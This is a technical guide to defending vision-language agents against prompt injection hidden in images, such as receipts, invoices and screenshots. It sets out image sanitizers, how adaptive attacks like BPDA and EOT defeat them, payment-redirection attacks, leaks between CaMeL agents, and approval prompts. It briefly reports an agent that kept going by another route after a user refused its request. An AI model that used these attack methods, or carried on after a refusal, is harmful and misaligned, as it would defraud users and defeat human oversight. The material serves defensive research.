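The average share of words a text detector finds is a poor measure of security. Detectors tend to miss whole sentences in styles they handle badly, such as handwriting, widely spaced letters or curved text. A detector that misses only one word in 50 can therefore let through a whole 12-word instruction, which would almost never happen if its misses were random. An attacker needs only one style that the detector misses and the model can read, so the detector's builder should report the result for the worst style tested as well as the average.

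After covering the text, the sanitizer can ask a separate copy of the model that will receive the image, with no tools or private data, to transcribe any remaining words. If the copy finds any, the sanitizer covers those too. But a surviving instruction could make this copy report nothing, so an ordinary OCR program, which doesn't follow instructions, should also check the image.

Some instructions use pictures instead of text, so a sanitizer has no text to find. NVIDIA researchers describe attacks that use sequences resembling emojis or rebus puzzles, in which pictures stand for words or sounds. They recommend moving from filtering a model's input toward controlling its output.

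Once the sanitizer has found text, it can treat it in several ways.

| Method | Effect on sorting holiday photographs | Effect on reading an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the text with solid blocks | Removes nothing the user needs | Removes everything the user asked for |
| Paint over it with matching background | Leaves a more natural picture, with some invented detail | Removes the same content and hides the fact that it existed |
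| Extract it and discard the image | Removes the scene itself | Keeps the words, but may lose layout, stamps and some digits |
| Extract it and keep the image | Leaves the instruction in place | Leaves the instruction in place, in two forms |

Covering the detected text is the best choice for the photo sorter. The blocks should be solid, because models can read text through a moderate blur, and slightly larger than the text. The sanitizer can fill each block with the average color of its surroundings, which preserves the photo's main colors.

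Inpainting uses an image generator to replace text with plausible background, such as wall or sky. This may help when solid blocks would confuse the model, but it can also mislead the user. If a user asks what is written on a shop sign that has been replaced with wall, the model may answer that there is no sign, whereas with a gray block it could answer that something covers the sign.

**Extraction** keeps perturbations and unreadable marks from reaching the model if the model receives only the extracted text. But a printed instruction still gets through, and it arrives as typed text, which removes the protection that came from receiving it as part of an image.

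Software that removes injected passages from the text only partly solves this problem. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues compared three defenses on documents that were already text, so OCR errors played no part. Without a defense, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 87.5% of cases. PromptLocate, which finds and deletes injected passages, lowered this only to 85.7%, and DataSentinel, which blocks suspicious documents, lowered it to 69.6%. DataFilter, which rewrites documents, lowered it to 12.5%, but the model then answered all the questions about the document correctly in only 87% of cases, down from 99%. Turning the same documents into images with Pictionary lowered the attack success rate to 3.6% with no loss of correct answers.

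This suggests that a sanitizer for scanned documents could extract the text, discard the original image and print the text again as a new, plain picture. The attacker would lose control over the font, size, position and contrast, and the model would not receive the instruction as typed text. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues found that placing the text on a mock page of search results lowered the attack's success rate by another 6 to 8 points on three models. They didn't test the combination on scans, and the model could still read a well-worded instruction.

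Each conversion can also introduce reading errors. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues asked models to transcribe clean images of text and checked the strings that contained a digit, an @ sign or a web address. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro copied all of them correctly, while GPT-5.5 copied 97.3% and Claude Haiku 4.5 92.7%. Many of the errors were in long numbers, where a model dropped a zero or repeated a group of digits. GPT-5.5's error rate of 27 in 1,000 is far above the receipt reader's tolerance of 1 in 1,000, although a short total is easier to copy than a bank account number. The combination needs two such readings, one by the OCR software and one by the model.

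### Whose words are on the invoice?

Suppose an office asks an AI agent to enter supplier invoices into its accounts, and one invoice says "pay within 30 days". This is a command, but it is also the payment term the office needs, so a filter that deletes every command would remove it. A filter that keeps the sentence still needs a rule for "pay into the account below", which appears on both honest and fraudulent invoices.

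An honest invoice and a forged one can match in every pixel except those of the account number. The image doesn't show which account belongs to the supplier, so the office has to check the number against its own records to tell the invoices apart. In steganography, the account number is a supraliminal channel, because the sanitizer can't change it without spoiling the invoice.

Even a genuine supplier has no authority over the agent. The agent should treat "Pay within 30 days" on an invoice as information about what the supplier expects, and record the date without sending any money. If the user has asked it to pay all invoices as they fall due, it should make the payment. A sanitizer that examines only the image can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't have the user's request.

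The two defensive instructions that Chen and colleagues tested take the user's role into account, but the attacks in their tests called tools unrelated to the user's question. An attack on the invoice could instead use the payment tool the user has authorized and change only the recipient. Telling the agent to use tools only when the user asks would not prevent this, because the user did ask for a payment. Telling it to treat the text as data wouldn't help either, because the false account number is data.

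A filter can still remove sentences that don't belong on an invoice. A supplier has no reason to name an agent's tools or tell an AI model how to begin its answer, so removing such lines loses nothing the office needs. A careful attacker would then have to write something a real supplier might write, such as a notice that the company has changed banks.

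## Testing the sanitizer against attackers who know it

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it has to pass, as when an attacker rewords an instruction to get it past a filter. A sanitizer can stop every attack in a published collection and still fail against an adaptive one. In a sound test, the tester therefore states what the attacker knows and may change, builds attacks designed to get past the sanitizer, measures performance on each type of ordinary task separately, and reports how uncertain the results are.

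### What the attacker knows and may change

A defense can look strong only because the attacker in the test doesn't know about it. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five transformations that could protect image classifiers from perturbations. Three were simple: averaging the classifier's answers over random crops, reducing the color depth, and JPEG compression at quality 75. The fourth, total variation minimization, drops a random half of the pixels and reconstructs the simplest picture that fits the rest. The fifth, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from 5 × 5 pixel patches taken from clean images.

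The best defense stopped 60% of attacks by attackers who had the classifier and 90% of attacks by those who didn't, but neither group took the transformation into account. The researchers expected even an informed attacker to have trouble getting around total variation minimization and image quilting, because both are random and have no usable gradient.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends listing everything the attacker may know about a defense, including its random choices, and whether the attacker can query the model. A demanding but realistic list for the receipt reader might look like this.

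| Item | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Sanitizer | The attacker has a copy with all its settings |
| Random choices | The attacker knows the range of settings but not which one the next upload will get |
| Model | The attacker can send it images and read its answers |
| User's request | The attacker knows that the office asks for the total |
| Changes to the image | Any, because the attacker can print the receipt |
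| Computing power | No fixed limit |

Athalye and colleagues object to artificially limiting an attacker's computing power. If attacking one defense takes one second and attacking another takes ten, the second defense hasn't made the model any more robust.

The list also makes the final claim testable. Testers can check whether an attacker who has the sanitizer and can query the model triggers an unrequested payment with at most 1% of receipts, but they can't check a claim as vague as "resists visual prompt injection."

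### Attacks that pass through the sanitizer

Attackers search for a perturbation by following the model's gradients, but rounding can make a gradient zero. If JPEG rounds the strength of a pattern to a multiple of 40, raising the strength from 15 to 16 doesn't change the output, so the attacker can't use the gradient to decide how to adjust the pattern.

Athalye and colleagues get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real sanitizer, calculates the gradient on its output, and applies that gradient to the original image as if the sanitizer had changed nothing:

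$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Here $g$ is the sanitizer, $f$ is the model's score for the answer the attacker wants, and $\hat{x}$ is the current attack image. The result is slightly wrong, but because a useful sanitizer produces an image that resembles its input, the direction is right often enough for a search with many rounds to work.

Randomness causes a different problem for the attacker, because a perturbation that works for one random crop may fail for the next. The attacker can use expectation over transformation (EOT), which runs the sanitizer several times in each round and averages the gradients to favor changes that help under most random settings. Ten runs per round were enough to defeat one randomized defense.

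Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to the strongest defense from Guo and colleagues and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%. They used the smallest perturbation size that Guo and colleagues had considered, and the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label every time.

Another defense enlarged each image by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame. Its designers' strongest attack reduced the model's accuracy to 32.8%, and they considered it computationally impossible to mount an attack that accounted for many more random settings. An attack using expectation over transformation (EOT) reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if it worked in all ten of ten trials.

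Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses that a leading machine learning conference accepted in 2018. Seven relied on making gradients hard to use, and their attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

An attacker who uses printed instructions doesn't need gradients. To adapt the search that Chen and colleagues used to a sanitizer, a tester only has to pass each new version of the image through the sanitizer before the model reads it. Their comparison of simple defenses didn't include this step.

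The tester should also try several kinds of attack and count an image as a success for the attacker if any of them works. Suppose one attack works on 20 of 100 images and another works on 20 different ones. Each has an ASR of 20%, but an attacker who can use either has an ASR of 40%. If the builder improves the sanitizer, the tester has to build new attacks, because the old ones were adapted to the previous version.

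### Purification under stronger tests

Researchers have repeatedly lowered their estimates of how well diffusion purification works. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023), *DiffAttack* (2023) and *ADBM* (2024) all attacked it with better gradients than earlier tests. The table shows how often a classifier still labeled attack images correctly, so higher is better for the defender. The images come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 pixel pictures.

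| Source | Purifier | Accuracy in the earlier test | Accuracy in the stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | DiffPure | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| Lee and Kim | GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| *DiffAttack* | DiffPure | 70.6% | 46.9% |
| *ADBM* | DiffPure | 71.3% | 45.8% |

The earlier tests were weak largely because purification runs a denoising model many times, and calculating the gradient through every run takes a lot of memory. Some researchers instead used BPDA, which assumes that the sanitizer changes almost nothing. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), that assumption is reasonable for blurring and JPEG compression but wrong for diffusion purifiers, which alter even clean images substantially. Testing every sanitizer with BPDA therefore makes purification look better than it is. In Lee and Kim's comparison, DiffPure kept 81.5% accuracy against BPDA.

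Lee and Kim recommend calculating the gradient through the whole purifier or, if that takes too much memory, through a version with fewer denoising steps. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) shows how to compute exact gradients with less memory.

Testing a sanitizer against attackers who know it still takes a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack that ran for two days on two A100 graphics processors. It targeted a purifier weakened to nine denoising steps and lowered estimated worst-case accuracy on 64 images, all correctly classified at the start, to 14.1%, or 9 images.

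In these tests, an attack only had to make the classifier give a wrong label, which is much easier than making a VLM produce an exact tool call. The tests are a good reason to doubt that DiffPure's 0% ASR on VLMs would hold against an informed attacker, but they don't show how far the ASR would rise.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studies agents that read web pages from screenshots, which are closer to the systems a builder would want to protect. Its attacker calculates gradients through the purifier and averages over the random noise. To check whether this attack was strong enough, the researchers extended it to 180 rounds on 20 pages and added another search from a fresh start. The agent's accuracy fell by a further 2.5 percentage points with one purifier (interval 0 to 7.5) and 15 points with another (interval 2.5 to 30), so the shorter attack had made the second purifier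 look better than it was.

They also raised the limit on the perturbation from 8 to 128 gray levels on ten pages. At 128, an attacker can turn a whole page an almost uniform gray, so a strong attack should reduce the agent to guessing. Accuracy was still 30% with one purifier and 35% with the other. Unless guessing explains those figures, a stronger attack probably exists.

This check follows a list of five warning signs from Athalye and colleagues. A tester should suspect a weak search if:

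- a single large step works better than many small ones
- an attack without gradients beats one with them
- an attack fails even when it may change the image without limit
- random guessing finds attacks that the search misses
- larger perturbations don't work better

However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defense can show none of these signs and still appear strong only because the attack used to test it was weak.

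### Adaptive attacks on defenses against injected text

Language-model researchers later repeated the mistake of testing defenses with old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers). Attack success rates had been near zero in the original evaluations of most of these defenses, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

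Two of these defenses resemble the warnings that Chen and colleagues placed around extracted text. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. With a fixed set of attacks, the attack success rate against these two defenses was as low as 1%. When Nasr and colleagues had a language model rewrite the attacks and kept the best versions, the rate rose above 95% for both. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, it rose from 2% to 96%.

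Detectors did little better. The search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office instructions, so a stricter detector would also have rejected many harmless documents.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded in every case. The comparison favors the humans because many people were competing against one program, but it still shows that designers shouldn't rely on automated search alone. An easy first step is for them to try to break their own sanitizer by hand.

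All of these attacks used text, and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Current models may resist better, and instructions in images may work less often than instructions in text. The results still apply directly to a sanitizer that extracts text from an image and passes it to the model.

The tester also has to check how successes were counted. Language models that grade answers can make mistakes or be manipulated by the attack, so Nasr and colleagues checked every success by hand. For tool calls, ordinary software can compare the function name and arguments with the attacker's target.

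### Does unpredictability help?

A builder could change the sanitizer's settings at random to make it harder for attackers to evade. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* tested this idea on network traffic. The sender and receiver could use 50 hidden channels, each with one filter rule that could block it. They kept testing which channels were open while they sent their data.

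A fixed warden with 95% of the rules switched on delayed the transfer of 400 packets by only 1%, because the sender soon found a channel that was still open. A dynamic warden that switched on a random 40% of the rules and changed the selection every two seconds delayed the transfer by about 25% and forced the sender to transmit up to 35% more packets. The delay gives a detector more time to notice the transfer, but all the data still arrived.

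Delaying an attacker helps much less against visual prompt injection, where a single image can be enough. The attacker also doesn't need to find out which setting is active, because EOT optimizes a perturbation to work under most of them. Printed text that stays legible under the mildest setting gets through whenever the sanitizer uses that setting.

Randomness in a sanitizer makes a single attack less certain to succeed. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a test in which the accuracy of diffusion purification fell to 16.8% once the researchers controlled its random choices. Part of its apparent strength had come from noise the attacker couldn't predict.

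But an attacker who can resubmit an image gets new noise each time, and so another chance to succeed. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, point out that testing each image once underestimates this risk. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, conclude that purification fails as a defense once tests account for repeated submissions.

Suppose an image gets past 10% of the random settings. If the attacker submits it 20 times, the chance that it gets through at least once is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. A fixed sanitizer that blocks the image would block it all 20 times.

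A builder could calculate the random setting from a secret key and the image's pixels, so that identical uploads always get the same setting. An attacker could still change one pixel to get a new setting, so the service would also have to limit the number of attempts.

Keeping a defense secret also offers limited protection. MELON, one of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested, runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

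Randomizing the sanitizer's settings can slow an attacker down, but a builder shouldn't count on it to stop one. The tester should tell the attacker the full range of settings, submit each attack image several times, and report both the average success rate and the share of images that worked at least once.

### Ordinary tasks, one type at a time

The tester next measures how much the sanitizer harms normal use. An average isn't enough because it can hide a severe drop in performance on one type of task, like the one DiffPure caused on document questions.

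The same problem affects the combined score by which Nguyen and colleagues rank defenses, the harmonic mean of attacks stopped, $P$, and utility retained, $U$:

$$F = \frac{2PU}{P+U}$$

The score does expose useless defenses. CARE, one of the defenses compared, stopped every attack but left Qwen2-VL with 7.4% of its utility. CARE scored 13.8, lower than the 24.5 for the model with no defense.

But the score depends heavily on which tasks go into the average. The table shows the score for DiffPure on Qwen2-VL, recalculated with different groups of benchmarks. DiffPure stopped every attack in the test, so $P$ is always 100.

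| Tasks included | Utility kept | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| All thirteen | 68.5% | 81.3 |
| The eight not focused on reading text | About 90% | About 95 |
| The five on documents and other text | About 34% | About 51 |
| Documents alone | 15% | 26 |

For the photo sorter, DiffPure looks excellent. For the receipt reader, it scores 26, almost the same as having no defense.

The same score can also describe very different defenses. A sanitizer scores 81.3 whether it stops every attack and keeps 68.5% of the utility, or keeps all the utility and stops 68.5% of the attacks. In the second case, an attacker with ten independent attempts would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

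Weak attacks also raise the score. Plain-language instructions made GPT-5.5 call the attacker's tool in only 9% of cases, so a sanitizer that did nothing would score about 95 in a test that used only those attacks. Stronger attacks lower the score. AVERT's 98.7 on Qwen2-VL would fall to about 84 if it were calculated with the 25.8% attack success rate from AVERT's adaptive test.

A tester should therefore publish both parts of the score, the results for each type of task, and the success rate of the same attacks without a defense. The builder can then compare each figure with the job's limits, such as the receipt reader's limit of 1 additional error in 1,000.

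### How many trials are enough?

Suppose none of 300 attack images gets past the sanitizer. The true success rate could still be above zero, because a rare success might not occur in 300 trials. To find the highest rate that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence, the tester looks for the rate $p$ at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \quad \text{so } p \approx 1\%$$

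If no attack succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a rough upper limit on the success rate. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a success. The same rule applies to ordinary tasks. If the sanitizer causes no new mistakes on 300 receipts, it might still cause one in every 100, which is ten times the receipt reader's limit.

The calculation assumes independent trials. If a tester asks 30 questions about each of ten attack images, the 300 results provide much less information than results from 300 separate images would, because an image that fails with one question will often fail with the others. For example, AVERT's adaptive test with unknown questions used only 12 images for its 480 trials. The calculation also applies only to the kind of attack tested, and no number of trials can rule out a better attack.

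Repeated attempts make the requirement much stricter. With a 4% success rate and 100 independent images, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.96^{100} \approx 98\%$$

If the attack succeeds on 1% of images, the highest rate consistent with the 300 failures at 95% confidence, an attacker who sends 100 images has a 63% chance of at least one success. To keep that chance below 5%, the attack's success rate would have to be no more than about 0.05% per image. A tester would need about 5,800 independent trials without a successful attack to show this at 95% confidence.

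Real attempts are often related. If all 100 images rely on the same trick and the sanitizer removes it, they may all fail. But an attacker who learns from each failure can have a better chance of success than the formula gives.

### Claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It stops 99% of known attacks | The success rate of attacks rebuilt with the sanitizer in place |
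| No attack succeeded | The number of independent images, the highest success rate they allow, and the success rate of the same attacks without the sanitizer |
| It resists attackers who know how it works | Gradients through the complete sanitizer, longer searches, larger perturbations, and attempts by people |
| Attackers can't predict its settings | Attacks optimized over all the settings, with several submissions of each image |
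| It keeps 98% of utility | Separate scores for each type of task, including the smallest print that users need |
| It has the best combined score | Both parts of the score, the tasks in the average, and the score without a defense |
| It works with any model | A separate test on each model, including the service's own resizing, repeated after every update |
| It is provably secure | The largest change the proof covers, the part of the answer it protects, and all its assumptions |

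## Replacing the image with a limited record and restricting the model's actions

However well tested, a sanitizer that leaves a receipt legible also leaves a legible instruction in place. Developers can strictly limit what reaches the model that acts for the user by never sending it the picture. Instead, a second model with no tools reads the picture and fills in a short form, and ordinary software passes on only the entries that fit the form.

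### An isolated reader

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing an assistant between two large language models (LLMs). A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads material from strangers. A quarantined model reads that material and has no tools. In the original design, the privileged model can't read the quarantined model's answers either. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this rule by letting an answer through if it is a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list.

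For the receipt reader, the software starts a fresh copy of a vision-language model and gives it one receipt and the form. The model returns a date, an amount, a currency and a merchant. Ordinary code checks each entry against the permitted values and rejects the record if any entry fails. The acting model, which books the expense, receives only the four values.

The model that reads each receipt should have no access to private data and no memory of other receipts. A hidden instruction that takes control of the model can then falsify at most one record.

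### Counting the possible records

| Field | Permitted values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 3,653 days (ten years) | 11.8 |
| Amount | 10 million, from 0.00 to 99,999.99 | 23.3 |
| Currency | 180 | 7.5 |
| Merchant | 10,000 entries in the office's own list | 13.3 |
| Whole record | About 6.6 × 10¹⁶ | 55.9 |

The record can carry at most about 56 bits, equivalent to seven characters of text. Like the 768-bit limit for the 16 × 16 pixel thumbnail, this limit is based on the number of possible outputs, so it holds regardless of the image or what the acting model does with the record. The record can also include a total, which would be unreadable in the thumbnail.

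The form also matters because no record it allows contains a sentence. It replaces an unstructured picture with structured data, so code can reject any value that isn't permitted without judging whether the value is malicious.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) ranks types of answer by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer limits the influence of untrusted material to 1 bit, while free text sets no limit. Numbers also need a fixed range, because a very long whole number could spell out a sentence in character codes. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists for a similar reason.

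The 56-bit limit fails if anything else from the upload reaches the acting model, such as a file name or the reader's explanation of its answer. Developers can easily let an error message quote a rejected entry, so the software should report a fixed error code instead.

This design eases the conflict between security and legibility. The reader can receive a sharper picture than would be safe for a model with tools, because an instruction that survives sanitizing can't trigger a tool call.

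### A false total is still a valid total

The code accepts both 48.20 and 4,820.00, so an attacker might get the wrong amount into the record with a hidden instruction, a perturbation or a printed false receipt. Jacob and colleagues state that their method doesn't prevent this kind of deception.

The office can limit the damage by choosing the record's fields carefully. The merchant field refers to an entry in the office's own list, which supplies the payment details, so a receipt can't redirect money to a new account. A person handles receipts from unknown merchants. The office can also set a lower maximum amount and compare each record with its card statement, which whoever wrote the receipt doesn't control.

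Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, study the same problem in agents that read screens and documents. They point out that a false reading can authorize an action even if the image contains no command. In their system, the model may propose a tool call but can't supply the evidence for it. Separate programs check the visible text, the page's code and the data that browsers provide for screen readers, and a fixed rule allows the call only if every required fact has support. The system carried out no unsafe actions in 200 complete tasks. When the researchers removed the comparison between sources, 40% of attacks based on false claims got through.

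The sources have to be independent for this to work. Running two text-recognition programs on a receipt adds little protection against forgery, because both read the page the attacker printed.

### Questions the form didn't foresee

The main drawback of a fixed form is that it can't be used to answer new questions. If the office later wants to know whether a receipt includes alcohol, the four fields don't contain that information. A yes-or-no field for alcohol would add only 1 bit, but no short list of choices can convey why a hotel added a surcharge.

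Jacob and colleagues measured this cost in three text-based tasks.

| Task | What the isolated model may pass on | Solved without protection | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a product | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each review | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Arranging a meeting by e-mail | Time slots from a fixed list | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Fixing a software bug | Type of bug, file numbers and line numbers | 68.3% | 45.0% |

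The attack success rate fell from 31.7%, 63.0% and 98.9% to zero in all three. The protection did not reduce task success where a few numbers or time slots were enough, but it reduced successes by a third in bug fixing, where much of the useful information is in the wording of the bug report. Finding a suitable form for that task also took considerable testing.

A more flexible version lets the acting model write its own questions. In Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, software puts labeled placeholders over the parts of a web page that come from strangers, including images. The acting model can send an isolated model any question about a covered part, but must specify the type of answer, such as a date or yes/no. On ten test websites, agents solved as many tasks as without the protection, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost.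 On the software platform GitLab, they couldn't answer questions such as what new feature a user was requesting.

A builder who adopts this version should cap the number of questions about each image. Otherwise, the acting model could extract text one letter at a time and reconstruct the attacker's sentence.

### How one free-text field reopens the channel

Suppose the developer replaces the list of merchants with a free-text name of up to 40 characters. With 95 printable characters to choose from, the field can carry

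$$40 \times \log_2 95 \approx 263 \text{ bits}$$

This is about 20 times as much as the list allowed. The larger problem is that 40 characters are enough for a short command, which would reach the acting model as typed text. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues found that models follow typed text more readily than text in an image.

A length limit makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests limiting software function names to 30 characters when a coding agent needs them from an untrusted source. It calls a successful injection through such a format unlikely, which is a weaker claim than the one for fixed fields.

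If the office needs the text, the software can follow Willison's original rule by storing the text and giving the acting model only a label for it. The acting model never reads the text but can tell the software to copy it into the accounts. Jacob and colleagues' calendar agent handles meeting descriptions this way.

The isolated model's text can still do harm where it is sent. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which an injected instruction can't add a tool call but makes the isolated model quote private notes in its reply, which the agent then sends as planned. An isolated model that writes free text should therefore receive only information that the recipient may see.

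Another agent may also read the text later. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* with CaMeL, a system introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a program for the whole task before any untrusted data arrives, and the software tracks where each value came from. The researchers connected three CaMeL-protected agents and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction hidden in the database passed into the summary, which the coordinating agent included in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's words and also e-mailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

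The remedy was to send the data separately from the request, so that the receiving agent's privileged model never reads it. On the researchers' benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and 0.0% with the separate data channel. The 0.2% still matters because an attacker who knows about the gap can target it. An accounting system has the same gap if it stores notes from receipts and another agent later reads them.

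### When the acting model has to see the picture

Some tasks, such as describing a photograph or operating a computer from screenshots, can't be done from a limited record of the image. For these cases, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that once an agent has taken in untrusted material, that material must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

An assistant that only describes photographs can follow the rule by having no tools. Its answers can still leak private data to an attacker through the address of a link, so the application should display them without working links or images loaded from the web.

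Costa and colleagues built FIDES, a system that enforces a similar rule for agents with tools. It labels all data as trusted or untrusted and can block sensitive tool calls once the acting model has read untrusted data. In a text-based test with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. With no attack present, FIDES reduced the share of tasks solved from 75.0% to 59.0% in office work and from 98.8% to 52.5% in banking. Many of the banking tasks failed because they required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rule forbids. The stronger model o1 did better under the restrictions, solving 68% of the travel tasks with FIDES compared with 41% for GPT-4o. Both models are old, so the restrictions may reduce current models' performance less.

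Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect, because the right next step depends on what the screen shows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a planner writes the complete plan in advance, with alternatives for what might appear. An isolated vision model then finds buttons and answers yes-or-no questions about the screen. The researchers tested this on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the protection. The protected version solved 28% of them on the first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts, though the second figure is useful only if there is a way to identify which attempt worked.

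Like the receipt reader, the vision model can return false but valid answers. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. When the plan called for closing any cookie notice, the vision model gave the position of the fake one, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. Comparing the answer with the page's code stopped only some versions of the attack. A second model did not reliably distinguish fake notices from real ones, and a perturbation in the advertisement got past both checks.

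Nikolić and colleagues' masking is less restrictive, since the acting model still sees the trusted parts of the page. It relies on an honest site owner and on correct labels for everything that comes from strangers. When a language model inferred the labels from the page's structure, it missed no groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and 10–11% on GitLab. A photograph has no such structure, so the software can't identify which parts a stranger added.

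### Asking the user before sensitive actions

The user can also approve each sensitive action, as Trail of Bits recommends. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how well people judge such requests. They showed each of 80 volunteers 12 requests from a simulated agent, half of them unsafe, and compared four kinds of approval prompt.

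| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, plus the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

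With an ordinary prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Better prompts reduced that share substantially, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

Real users will probably do worse. The volunteers made only 12 decisions, and the large number of unsafe requests may have kept them alert. Someone who has approved 999 harmless payments has less reason to examine the next one. In a survey of 16 users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read the prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage to files by AI agents. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the agent had automatic approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

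A builder should therefore ask for approval only rarely. Approving 2,000 receipts a month at 33 seconds each would take about 18 hours. If the software asked only about unknown merchants, large amounts and mismatches with the card statement, it might make 40 requests, which would take 22 minutes.

The software should write the approval prompt from the actual details of the tool call, because a hijacked model could describe the call misleadingly. If the details change after approval, the software should ask again. The agent must have no access to the approval settings. Trail of Bits notes that earlier attacks on coding agents bypassed confirmation by changing the configuration. A refusal should stop the task. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route.

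For a receipt, the prompt should show the original image next to the amount and the merchant. The user can then notice that the record has 4,820.00 where the receipt has 48.20. If the attacker printed the false total on the receipt itself, the record and the image will match, and the user can catch the error only by checking an outside source such as the card statement.
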